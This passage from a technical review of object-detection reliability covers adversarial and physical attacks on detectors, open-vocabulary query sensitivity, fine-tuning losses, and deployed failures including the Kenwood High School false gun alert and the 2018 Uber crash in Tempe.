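|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

The mixture worked best overall. It came within about a point of the best result against each attack, though it lowered the score on clean photographs by 2.8 points. Winter and colleagues attribute the mixture's advantage to the attacks' different effects, since OSFD disrupts localisation and classification while EBAD mainly changes categories. Replacing three-quarters of the CAA-attacked training images with clean ones lowered the score against OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0 and raised the score on clean photographs by only about 2 points.

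These results may overstate the protection. The researchers seem to have tested the retrained detectors on images computed against the original YOLOv3, and such attacks can depend on a network's exact weights. An older attack, TOG, lowered the score of one implementation of YOLOv3 from 78.7 to 1.9, but the same images lowered another implementation's score only from 75.8 to 59.5. Retraining on clean photographs alone also raised the score against a weaker version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute that gain to the closer match between training and test photographs, but the change in weights could have contributed. A new attack computed on the retrained detector would be a harder test.

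### Physical attacks in simulation and on people

Nobody can photograph two patterns outdoors in exactly the same light and from exactly the same position, so *PADetBench* runs its tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. It tests 20 physical attacks, 8 on vehicle detection and 12 on person detection, against 48 detectors trained on COCO. Each attack appears in 7,200 images that combine 10 weather conditions, 5 distances and 16 camera directions with different objects and places.

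The attacks lowered detectors' average recall by up to 50 percent for vehicles but by less than 20 percent for people. The strongest vehicle attack reduced recall by more than 70 percent, while others reduced it by less than 20 percent. Most attacks on person detection also reduced recall by less than 20 percent, and with some patterns, detectors found more people than they did without them. The researchers suggest that the vehicle patterns worked better because their designers accounted for three-dimensional shape, whereas most patterns for people were flat patches that work only from certain directions.

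The attacks were less effective than their developers had reported. *PADetBench* attributes this to testing newer detectors than those the attacks were designed for and covering a wider range of conditions. Newer YOLO models were among the hardest to fool, but detectors with high detection scores were not reliably resistant. One limit of the simulation is that detectors trained on photographs may respond differently to rendered scenes.

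Tests with printed patches also give mixed results. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports partial success in hiding real people as they moved and turned, but in one demonstration the patches failed in most positions and rotations. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test filmed from a car as it approached a person with a patch on an A4 sheet. The detector's confidence was above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but with the patch, a small model, YOLOv4-tiny, missed the person for more than two seconds within the last four metres. The car must have averaged less than about 7 kilometres per hour over that distance, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary traffic speeds.

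Some defences are designed to find and remove a patch before detection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested them on 540 images of 30 types of patch at different distances, angles and light levels. Defences that worked on digital images generally worked on printed patches too. One exception, PAD, tended to misidentify people as patches, which caused detection errors.

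### False signs and commercial vehicles

In 2025, UC Irvine announced the first large-scale test of attacks on sign recognition in top-selling car brands. Its researchers used three representative attack designs to make some cars miss real signs and others detect signs that did not exist. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than the researchers had expected from earlier work.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. Suppose a sticker has a 90 percent chance of hiding a sign in each of 20 camera frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. A fake sign with only a 10 percent chance of being recognised in each frame would have an 88 percent chance of being recognised at least once. In practice, consecutive frames are not independent and a car may require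 several detections, but success rates per frame still overstate the danger from hidden signs and understate the danger from fake ones. Ningfei Wang, who led the study, said that faking a stop sign was "much easier than we expected".

In a later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made patterns that look like advertisements or graffiti but that detectors recognise as traffic signs. They drove two commercial vehicles past patterns representing a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign, ten times in each arrangement, and cleared the system's memory between runs. The vehicles still reported the false sign in 97 percent of trials.

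In this test, success meant that the sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen, which did not show that the car would brake. All the runs took place on a sunny afternoon. Ma and colleagues examined the effect on driving separately, in a simulator. Their false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten trials, while three earlier patterns never did. The main reason was that a detector recognised the new pattern from as far as 30 metres away. It recognised one of the earlier patterns from only about 15 metres, which left too little time to affect the car's decision.

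### Flaws in the network or features of the data

There are two main explanations for why such small changes work. One is that they exploit flaws in a particular network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed the other in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that images contain non-robust features, patterns that help predict the category but that people don't recognise and a small change can reverse. A network that learns these patterns is using real evidence that a person would not use.

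In their main experiment, the researchers train a new classifier only on images that look mislabelled, then test it on ordinary ones. To make each training image, they alter a picture slightly until an existing classifier assigns it a different, randomly chosen category, and use that category as its label. A picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled "ship". If the alterations were meaningless, the new classifier should do no better than chance.

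Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories. The new network was right 62.0 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. In a harder version, they gave every image the label of the next category in the list, so its visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. The new network was still right 33.4 percent of the time. The alterations therefore contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of those categories.

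Crawford and colleagues also found attacks that fit the first explanation. They trained several copies of the same network from different random starting points and computed image changes that fooled one copy but not the others. Networks trained on these images scored 11.3 and 7.8 percent in the two versions of the experiment, about the same as chance. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts returned 86 percent of these images to their correct category, whereas 95 percent of ordinary adversarial images stayed in the wrong one.

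The size of the change largely determined which explanation applied. With a budget of 3, about 40 percent of successful attacks barely affected the other copies. The share fell to 14.5 percent with a budget of 5 and to 0.2 percent with a budget of 8. Each explanation is therefore right for some attacks, at least in small image classifiers.

Researchers also dispute whether the useful patterns should be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these patterns were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. That would fit the finding by Burgert and colleagues that classifiers depend heavily on local shape.

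Attacks on detectors also seem to include both kinds. According to *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detectors, a patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87 percent of the time on YOLOv2. Patches computed on YOLO models succeeded only 4 to 30 percent of the time on Faster R-CNN, so much of their effect depended on the type of detector. Ma and colleagues computed their false stop signs on only one detector, but the signs had an average success rate of 83 percent across eight detectors.

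Those signs probably transferred well because they kept some of a stop sign's real properties. They still fooled detectors 82 percent of the time when the researchers left out the text, but only 69 percent without the colour and 62 percent without the shape. People depended more on the text. In a test of an earlier type of false sign, 68 percent of participants thought it was a real stop sign when it included the word "STOP", compared with 26 percent when it did not. People can see shape and colour too, so in this case detectors and people differed mainly in how much they relied on the same features.

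### Do attacks matter for ordinary reliability?

An attack shows how badly a detector can do on an image close to an ordinary photograph, but not how often a camera would produce such an image by chance. Images that exploit flaws specific to one network probably almost never occur by chance, since a slight crop or rotation usually restores the correct result. These flaws therefore matter mainly to people who expect an attacker.

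Attacks that exploit real features also point to mistakes a detector could make without an attacker, because it uses the same features on every image. If it mistakes a fake stop sign for a real one because of its shape and colour, it could do the same with an ordinary advertisement of similar shape and colour. Unaltered photographs do cause mistakes of this kind. For example, EfficientDet-D7 labelled coins as clocks.

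Defending a detector against attacks may not make it more reliable in ordinary use. Every version of YOLOv3 that Winter and colleagues trained on attacked images did worse on clean photographs than the version trained on clean ones, by 0.4 to 7.1 points. They also consider it an open question whether such training helps when the weather, lighting or camera changes.

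## Text queries and fine-tuning for new categories

Open-vocabulary detectors and general vision-language models accept category names as text and learn from image collections much larger and more varied than COCO. This training has nearly eliminated some older failures, but others remain. Text queries have also introduced new failures, because the output now depends on how the query is worded.

### From a phrase to a box

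An open-vocabulary detector has a text encoder, a network that turns each phrase into a vector (a list of numbers). The image side of the detector produces a vector of the same length for each candidate region. Training brings the vectors of matching phrases and regions closer together. To score a region for a phrase, the detector then measures how similar their vectors are.

Detectors differ in when they combine the text with the image. OWLv2 encodes them separately and compares them at the end. Grounding DINO, GLIP and OmDet-Turbo mix the phrases into the image features before scoring any boxes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, call the first design alignment-based and the second fusion-based. In a fusion-based detector, each phrase in the query can affect the scores for the others.

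A general vision-language model, such as Gemini or Qwen, outputs bounding boxes as text. The user typically lists the possible categories in a prompt and asks which are present, with their box coordinates in a structured format. The model usually gives no confidence scores, which are used to rank detections when calculating AP. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Roboflow100-VL* that this is one reason such models score poorly on detection benchmarks.

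### What web-scale training fixed

The clearest improvement is on drawn and stylised images. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O, a set of sketches, tattoos and other unusual images, without task-specific training on either. The model's effective robustness is therefore 55.7 − 0.45 × 56.4 = 30.3, slightly higher than EVA's 28.9. As with earlier large models, the training images may have included many drawings.

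Open-vocabulary detectors still score much lower on pixelated images and do badly on specialised ones. One of them, Grounding DINO, also misses some objects on ordinary roads.

### Roboflow100-VL

Robicheaux and colleagues built Roboflow100-VL from 100 datasets on Roboflow Universe, a website where people share image collections made for their own projects. They left out datasets with common categories or a single central object, and spent 1,693 hours labelling, reviewing and preparing the ones they kept. The benchmark has 164,149 images and more than 1.3 million labelled objects in 564 categories. Robinson and colleagues used the same 100 datasets to compare detectors tuned for COCO.

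The benchmark tests models with different amounts of training data. In the zero-shot setting, a model gets only the category names or written instructions. In the few-shot setting, it also gets ten labelled examples of each category. In the fully supervised setting, it trains on all the training images. The table gives mAP by type of image.

| Images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, names only | Grounding DINO, names only | Grounding DINO, fine-tuned on ten examples |
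|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 8.4 | 21.8 | 31.8 |
| Documents | 13.3 | 7.9 | 29.6 |
| Plants and animals | 22.4 | 28.2 | 40.8 |
| Industrial | 9.7 | 10.3 | 37.5 |
| Medical | 3.5 | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| Sports | 11.2 | 13.0 | 33.1 |
| Other | 17.1 | 18.1 | 32.6 |
| All 100 datasets | 13.3 | 15.7 | 33.3 |

Small YOLO models trained on all the images scored between 54.9 and 56.5, far above any model given only the category names. Grounding DINO's 15.7 is also far below its 49.2 on ODinW-13, which comes from the same website but has more familiar categories. The Gemini figures are less certain, because Robicheaux and colleagues give 13.3 in their main comparison but 5.6 in another table, and Carion and colleagues list 11.6.

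Written instructions did not reliably help. They raised the score of a large Qwen2.5-VL model from 5.4 to 7.4 but lowered Gemini's from 13.3 to 6.1.

Given only category names, SAM 3 scored 15.2, no better than Grounding DINO, although it leads a small version of Grounding DINO by more than 10 points on COCO. With ten examples, it reached 36.5. Robicheaux and colleagues used a subset of 20 datasets for a competition in 2025. The winning team scored 50.1 with ten examples per category, compared with 33.3 for fine-tuned Grounding DINO.

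General models have improved on this subset too, but they remain well behind the competition winner. *DetPO* (2026) finds better prompts automatically, without changing the model. With these prompts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.4, 9.2 points above the best specialised detector compared without fine-tuning. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) learns a prompt made of numbers rather than words and reports 14.2 for a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Repeating such few-shot tests with different random seeds changed the scores by 20 to 28 percent, so small differences mean little.

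### Why specialised images are hard

Even very large web collections contain few examples of rare things. Robicheaux and colleagues add that some images will always be missing because they are private or newer than the model. X-rays and thermal images look different from ordinary photographs, so a detector may lack both the right names and useful features for them.

Category names can be uninformative. Those in Roboflow100-VL include "DIP" and "MCP" (finger joints), "steatosis" (fat in the liver), and "block" and "set" (volleyball actions). A detector can't match "DIP" to a region unless it has learned what the letters refer to.

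The gains from ten examples suggest that the main obstacle differs by field. Grounding DINO improved by 27 points on industrial images, so it probably already had many useful features but had not linked them to the category names. On medical images it gained 16 points and still scored only 17.9. *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) also found that strong pre-trained models adapt well to plants, animals and even aerial scenes, but need more examples for medical images and documents. Robicheaux and colleagues say that labels are hard to verify in specialised fields, so faulty labels may also account for some of the low medical scores.

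Scores on aerial images started higher but rose only 10 points. These images average 16 labelled objects each, about twice as many as the medical images. Crowding or small objects may limit a detector even when it has learned the category names.

Even a familiar category name can also leave unclear what the labels cover. Kim and colleagues tested four detectors on 14,980 forest images, looking for missing people and belongings they might have left behind. Grounding DINO scored an AP of only 0.8 for "hat", but its average recall was 85.4, so it had placed well-fitting boxes on most of the hats. Fine-tuning raised AP to 53.3 and barely changed recall. Part of the low initial score probably reflects the labelling rules, which count hats on the ground but exclude those on people's heads, a distinction that the word "hat" alone doesn't convey.

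### Looking for things that are not there

Most queries in a detection test name something absent from the image. On average, a COCO photograph contains 7.7 labelled objects, so at least 72 of the 80 category names match nothing in it. A good detector has to return no boxes for those names.

Detecting objects from a text prompt is much easier when the prompt names only the categories present in the image. Robicheaux and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5-VL model's published score of 43.1 on ODinW-13 came from such prompts. When they listed every category, the score fell to 30.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 41.9 to 33.7. The lower figures are more realistic, because a user searching for a missing person doesn't know in advance whether that person is in the picture.

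Earlier studies found the same weakness. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested ten models with questions about absent objects, and all ten sometimes answered as if the objects were there. The error rate varied with whether the object suited the scene. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) shows that Grounding DINO and two ordinary detectors gave high scores to background objects outside COCO's categories.

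### SAM 3's separate decision about presence

Carion and colleagues argue that one part of a network should not have to decide both whether something is in the picture and where it is. The whole scene helps with deciding whether a phrase applies, but placing a box depends on local detail. SAM 3, a DETR-type model, therefore has a presence token, a learned vector that collects information from the whole image and estimates the probability that the named thing appears anywhere. Each object query estimates the probability that its own box matches, assuming the thing is present. The final score is

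score of a box = probability that the thing is present × probability that the box matches, given that it is present

If a fox-like dog gets a match score of 0.9 for "fox" but a presence score of only 0.1, the final score is 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system rejects the box.

To test this, Carion and colleagues used a new benchmark with many phrases naming things absent from the image. They counted only detections with confidence above 0.5, as a deployed system might. Their measure, cgF1, is 100 times the product of two scores. The first is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for whether the thing is in the image, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The second is F1 for finding its instances in images that contain it.

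| Version of SAM 3 | Presence (MCC) | Finding instances (F1, %) | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without presence token | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| With presence token | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |
| Trained without hard negatives | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| Trained with 30 hard negatives per image | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

The top two rows and the bottom two come from different experiments, so only the differences within each pair are meaningful. The presence token improved recognition but made the model slightly worse at finding instances, for a net gain of 1.5 points. Training with hard negatives, which are plausible phrases for things not in the image, made a much larger difference, although Carion and colleagues say the token is especially useful in combination with them.

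The full SAM 3 model scored 55.7 for boxes on this benchmark, compared with 24.5 for OWLv2, 3.4 for a small Grounding DINO model and 74.0 for people. The benchmark may favour SAM 3, because the same process produced its images and the model's training data. The fixed threshold also lowers the results of any detector that tends to give correct detections low confidence scores. Even so, SAM 3 was clearly worse than people at deciding whether something was present, with an MCC of 0.82 against 0.94.

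### Different words for the same object

Kim and colleagues also measured how the query affects person detection. They first varied which belongings they named alongside "person", then used the full list of six names and replaced "person" with other words. None of the detectors in this table were trained on the forest images.

| Query | Grounding DINO | GLIP | OmDet-Turbo | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
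| "Person" alone | 56.5 | 48.6 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| "Person" and one belonging | 55.2–58.7 | 55.8–58.7 | 51.4–53.9 | 58.0 |
| "Person" and five belongings | 57.8 | 56.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 |
| "Hiker" and five belongings | 58.6 | 22.2 | 52.6 | 56.5 |
| "Missing person" and five belongings | 53.7 | 56.0 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| "Victim" and five belongings | 58.9 | 49.8 | 47.1 | 54.5 |

OWLv2's results for "person" did not depend on the other names, as expected from a design that processes each phrase separately. The other three detectors' results changed, even though the people in the images were the same. Adding the name of a belonging helped GLIP. On average, it recovered 55 percent of the people that "person" alone had missed and lost fewer than 1 percent of those already found. Using the wrong synonym for "person" could do far more damage. For example, "hiker" cut GLIP's score by more than half.

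Fine-tuning did not remove this dependence on wording. Grounding DINO's score for "person" rose from 57.8 to 64.3 after Kim and colleagues trained it on forest images with that word in the query. For "missing person", it fell from 53.7 to 39.3.

Longer descriptions are harder still. Carion and colleagues limit SAM 3's text input to a noun with optional modifiers, such as "striped cat". For anything more complex, a general vision-language model sends SAM 3 simple queries and inspects the results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role, the combination scored 53.8 on short descriptions in the OmniLabel test but 37.7 on long ones.

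Negation is a particular problem for similarity scores. The query "mug without steam" contains the word "steam", which may raise the score of a steaming mug instead of excluding it. Some systems therefore let users give visual examples of what to exclude. In SAM 3, a user can draw a box around a wrong detection to mark it as a negative example. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) applies the same idea to look-alikes, for example by using a picture of a muffin as a negative example when the target is a Chihuahua.

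### Losing the name and losing the box

When category names alone are not enough for a detector to find new objects, the usual remedy is to fine-tune it on a few hundred images, but this can make it worse at categories it has already learned. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, measured this effect by comparing detectors before and after fine-tuning. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned detectors on 185 images from a collection with 22 categories, then tested them on 21,861 COCO objects from categories that the original training had covered but the fine-tuning did not name.

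They measured coverage, the share of these objects that at least one of a detector's top 300 boxes fits, regardless of the box's label. The table shows coverage at an IoU of 0.5 and how many percentage points it drops at the stricter threshold of 0.7.

| Detector | mAP on the new categories | Coverage before | Coverage after | Points lost at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR | 91.0 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 5.1 |
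| YOLOX | 80.7 | 92.1% | 82.3% | 12.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.8 | 95.1% | 85.1% | 17.7 |
| OWLv2 | 79.8 | 98.0% | 78.0% | 52.2 |

OWLv2's score on the new categories rose from 63.8 to 79.8, while its coverage of other objects fell by 20 points. A developer who tested only the new categories would not see this loss.

Of the four detectors, only OWLv2 could still name the old categories, because the others' classifiers had been replaced. Its AP on the old categories fell from 55.6 to 7.2, a loss of 87 percent, while coverage at an IoU of 0.5 fell by only a fifth. It still drew boxes around most objects but could no longer label them correctly with useful confidence. When Bui and colleagues retrained only parts of the network, the detector again lost a larger share of its AP than of its coverage in all six versions.

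The two losses partly overlap. AP also depends on how tightly boxes fit, and OWLv2's coverage at an IoU of 0.7 fell by more than half, so looser boxes must account for some of the lost AP. The comparison covers only one detector and one new collection of images. Coverage is a lenient measure, since a system that acts only on named detections would never use most of the 300 boxes. Coverage matters more for a robot or car that treats any likely object as a possible obstacle.

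Much of the coverage is lost because the fine-tuned network still produces a suitable box but ranks it too low. YOLOX computes 8,400 candidate boxes for each image. When Bui and colleagues counted all of them instead of the top 300, the loss at an IoU of 0.5 shrank from 10.5 points to 0.8. At an IoU of 0.7, about half of the loss came from boxes that had moved.

Fine-tuning can teach a detector that unlabelled objects are background, but this does not account for most of the lost coverage. When Bui and colleagues blocked most of that training signal in two detectors, they recovered only 5 to 16 percent of the lost coverage at an IoU of 0.5. Blocking it in Faster R-CNN's classifier as well raised the recovery to about a fifth.

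Freezing part of the network is a common precaution, but it was unreliable. RF-DETR lost 5.1 points at an IoU of 0.7 when the whole network was free to change, and up to 10.4 when only some of it was. A simpler repair worked in every case they tried, covering three detectors and two collections:

new weights = 0.25 × original weights + 0.75 × fine-tuned weights

The same formula applies to the stored averages that the network uses to normalise its features. Mixing lowered mAP on the new categories by at most 2.5 points and required no further training. Developers can check whether they need mixing by running the detector on COCO images before and after fine-tuning.

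### Surgical tools

*Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* compared three general models with Grounding DINO and also found a gap between naming instruments and locating them. The test used 1,125 video frames of robot-assisted prostate surgery, containing 2,861 instruments of seven types. Because the general models gave no confidence scores, the study counted errors of each TIDE type instead of calculating AP.

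Before fine-tuning, two of the general models were almost useless. LLaVA1.5 reported all seven instruments in every frame, although no frame contained more than five, and often placed the boxes at random. InternVL3.5 missed 2,623 of the 2,861 instruments. Qwen2.5 and Grounding DINO did better, as the table shows. Fine-tuning used 2,324 frames from other videos.

| Number of errors | Qwen2.5, before | Grounding DINO, before | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Grounding DINO, fine-tuned |
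|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed instrument | 1,170 | 1,365 | 329 | 351 |
| Wrong name | 1,313 | 1,516 | 249 | 299 |
| Loose box | 229 | 171 | 140 | 56 |
| Wrong name and loose box | 471 | 673 | 81 | 17 |
| Box on background | 337 | 272 | 133 | 49 |
| Duplicate | 0 | 2 | 0 | 79 |

Qwen2.5 made fewer naming errors, while Grounding DINO placed boxes more accurately. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's broad training on images and text and to Grounding DINO's training for detection. The comparison is approximate because Grounding DINO's counts depend on its confidence threshold of 0.28. The researchers struggled to find a suitable threshold for YOLO-World, another open-vocabulary detector. Reasonable values often gave no detections, and lower values gave too many false ones.

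### Humanity's First Exam

General models have become much stronger since these versions of Qwen and LLaVA, but they still get some simple visual questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, which combines counting with an attribute and a negation.

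The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on every version in a family, their average fell to 86 percent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴).

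Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text, which suggests that the models often failed to extract the necessary information from the image. The 73 percent figure depends on the mix of questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, so the results don't show how often models fail on ordinary pictures.

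Counting mugs is similar to detecting them because the model must find each mug once, and a missed object or a duplicate can make the answer wrong. But the exam doesn't require boxes or confidence scores, so it can't measure how accurately a model locates objects or how it would perform at a chosen threshold. A model can also miss one mug, count another twice and still give the right total, whereas a detection test would record both errors.

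## Failures in deployed systems

In a deployed system, other software and people act on a detector's output, and they can correct its mistakes or make them worse. A benchmark score measures only the detector. Incident investigations can reveal more because they reconstruct what each part of the system did and when.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, armed police went to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a gun-detection program flagged a student who was holding a bag of crisps. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), which is based on a lawsuit by four students, eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched them and found no weapons.

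Omnilert, a company in Virginia, makes the program. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the program searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely a threat is. Omnilert's staff review alerts above the operating threshold before sending them to the school. School safety officials then either cancel an alert or validate it, which brings in the police. According to the lawsuit, the program gave this alert a probability of 90 percent.

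Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

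The detector made its mistake by 7:04, and Omnilert's reviewers missed it. The officials responsible for checking alerts caught it within two minutes. The police came because the principal, who had received the alert only for information, did not know it had been cancelled.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how this happened. It found that 15 people received the alert, 10 of them in the police department, according to the Banner. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the message cancelling the alert. They recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

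Accounts of the detector's own error differ but are compatible. The inspector general concluded that the program had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand as well as to the bag. An Omnilert spokesperson, quoted in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and "the way it was being held". The student, Taki Allen, told a television station that he was holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to ABC 17 News. A detector computes its score from everything in a region, so the hand, the bag and the light could all have contributed. Filming the same hand with and without the bag would help to separate their effects.

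The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. Both statements can be true, because the design relies on people to reject false alarms. But the company's own reviewers were among those people, and they passed the alert on.

The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the program detects objects and does not use race or gender. Allen's family, who are Black, dispute this. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule out bias, because a detector can make more errors for one group without any data on group membership. Pedestrian detectors, for example, miss children more often than adults, although age is not one of their inputs. A proper check would compare false-alarm rates between groups of students.

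The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says on its page *Omnilert* that they want damages and a court order. The order would bar the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. The group also recommends that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert.

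### False alarms when guns are rare

Even an extremely accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if it searches for something rare enough. Suppose a school has 100 cameras, and a detector judges one frame per second from each of them for ten hours a day:

100 cameras × 36,000 frames = 3,600,000 decisions a day

If the detector raises a false alarm on one frame in a million, it produces about four false alarms a day, or nearly 650 in a 180-day school year. If a gun is visible once that year and the detector finds it, only about one alarm in 650 is real. That is a precision of 0.15 percent, even though the detector correctly classifies about 99.9999 percent of the frames without guns.

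These figures are hypothetical, and they treat every frame as independent. In practice, a detector that mistakes an umbrella for a gun in one frame will probably do so in the next, so false alarms would come in bursts and staff would have fewer separate incidents to check. A larger system would produce more false alarms. Baltimore County's system covers more than 7,000 cameras, according to the district, and would produce about 250 a day at the same hypothetical rate.

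An ordinary test set would not reveal this problem, because precision depends on how common the target is. On 1,000 photographs with guns and 1,000 without, the same detector would almost certainly raise no false alarms, so its precision would be 100 percent. To measure an error rate of one in a million, a developer would need many millions of ordinary frames, preferably from the cameras the system will use.

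The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99 percent of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives. Matthews points to more specific findings from the inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required notifying the police.

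That ratio is not the detector's error rate, because some of the other alerts were for replica weapons or for objects that deserved a closer look, and we can hardly expect a detector to tell a good replica from a real gun on a security camera. But the ratio shows how heavily the system depends on the people who review its output.

If the Kenwood alert did score 90 percent, a threshold of 95 would have suppressed it, but would also have suppressed alerts for real guns that scored 90. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit from a student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, in which another student killed a 16-year-old girl. The injured student alleges that Omnilert's program was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit detection.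 No court has established these claims.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A human operator was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how its software had interpreted Herzberg's movements.

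The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles per hour as Herzberg crossed from the left. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the later labels all came from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
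| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and the wrong labels did harm mainly because of how the software used them to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

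Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. With only one position, it could not detect that the object was moving. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record several new positions, it still assigned the object a goal along the lane rather than across it. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's path, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the software predicted each time that she would stay out of it.

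The car could probably have stopped if the software had predicted her path correctly when it first labelled her a bicycle. According to the NTSB's figures, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact at that moment. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop. When the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 20 metres remained, and stopping would have taken about 27 metres even with immediate braking at the maximum allowed.

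The software did not brake then either. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. When the pause ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard to lessen the severity of a collision it could not avoid. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

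Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the operator in this car was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

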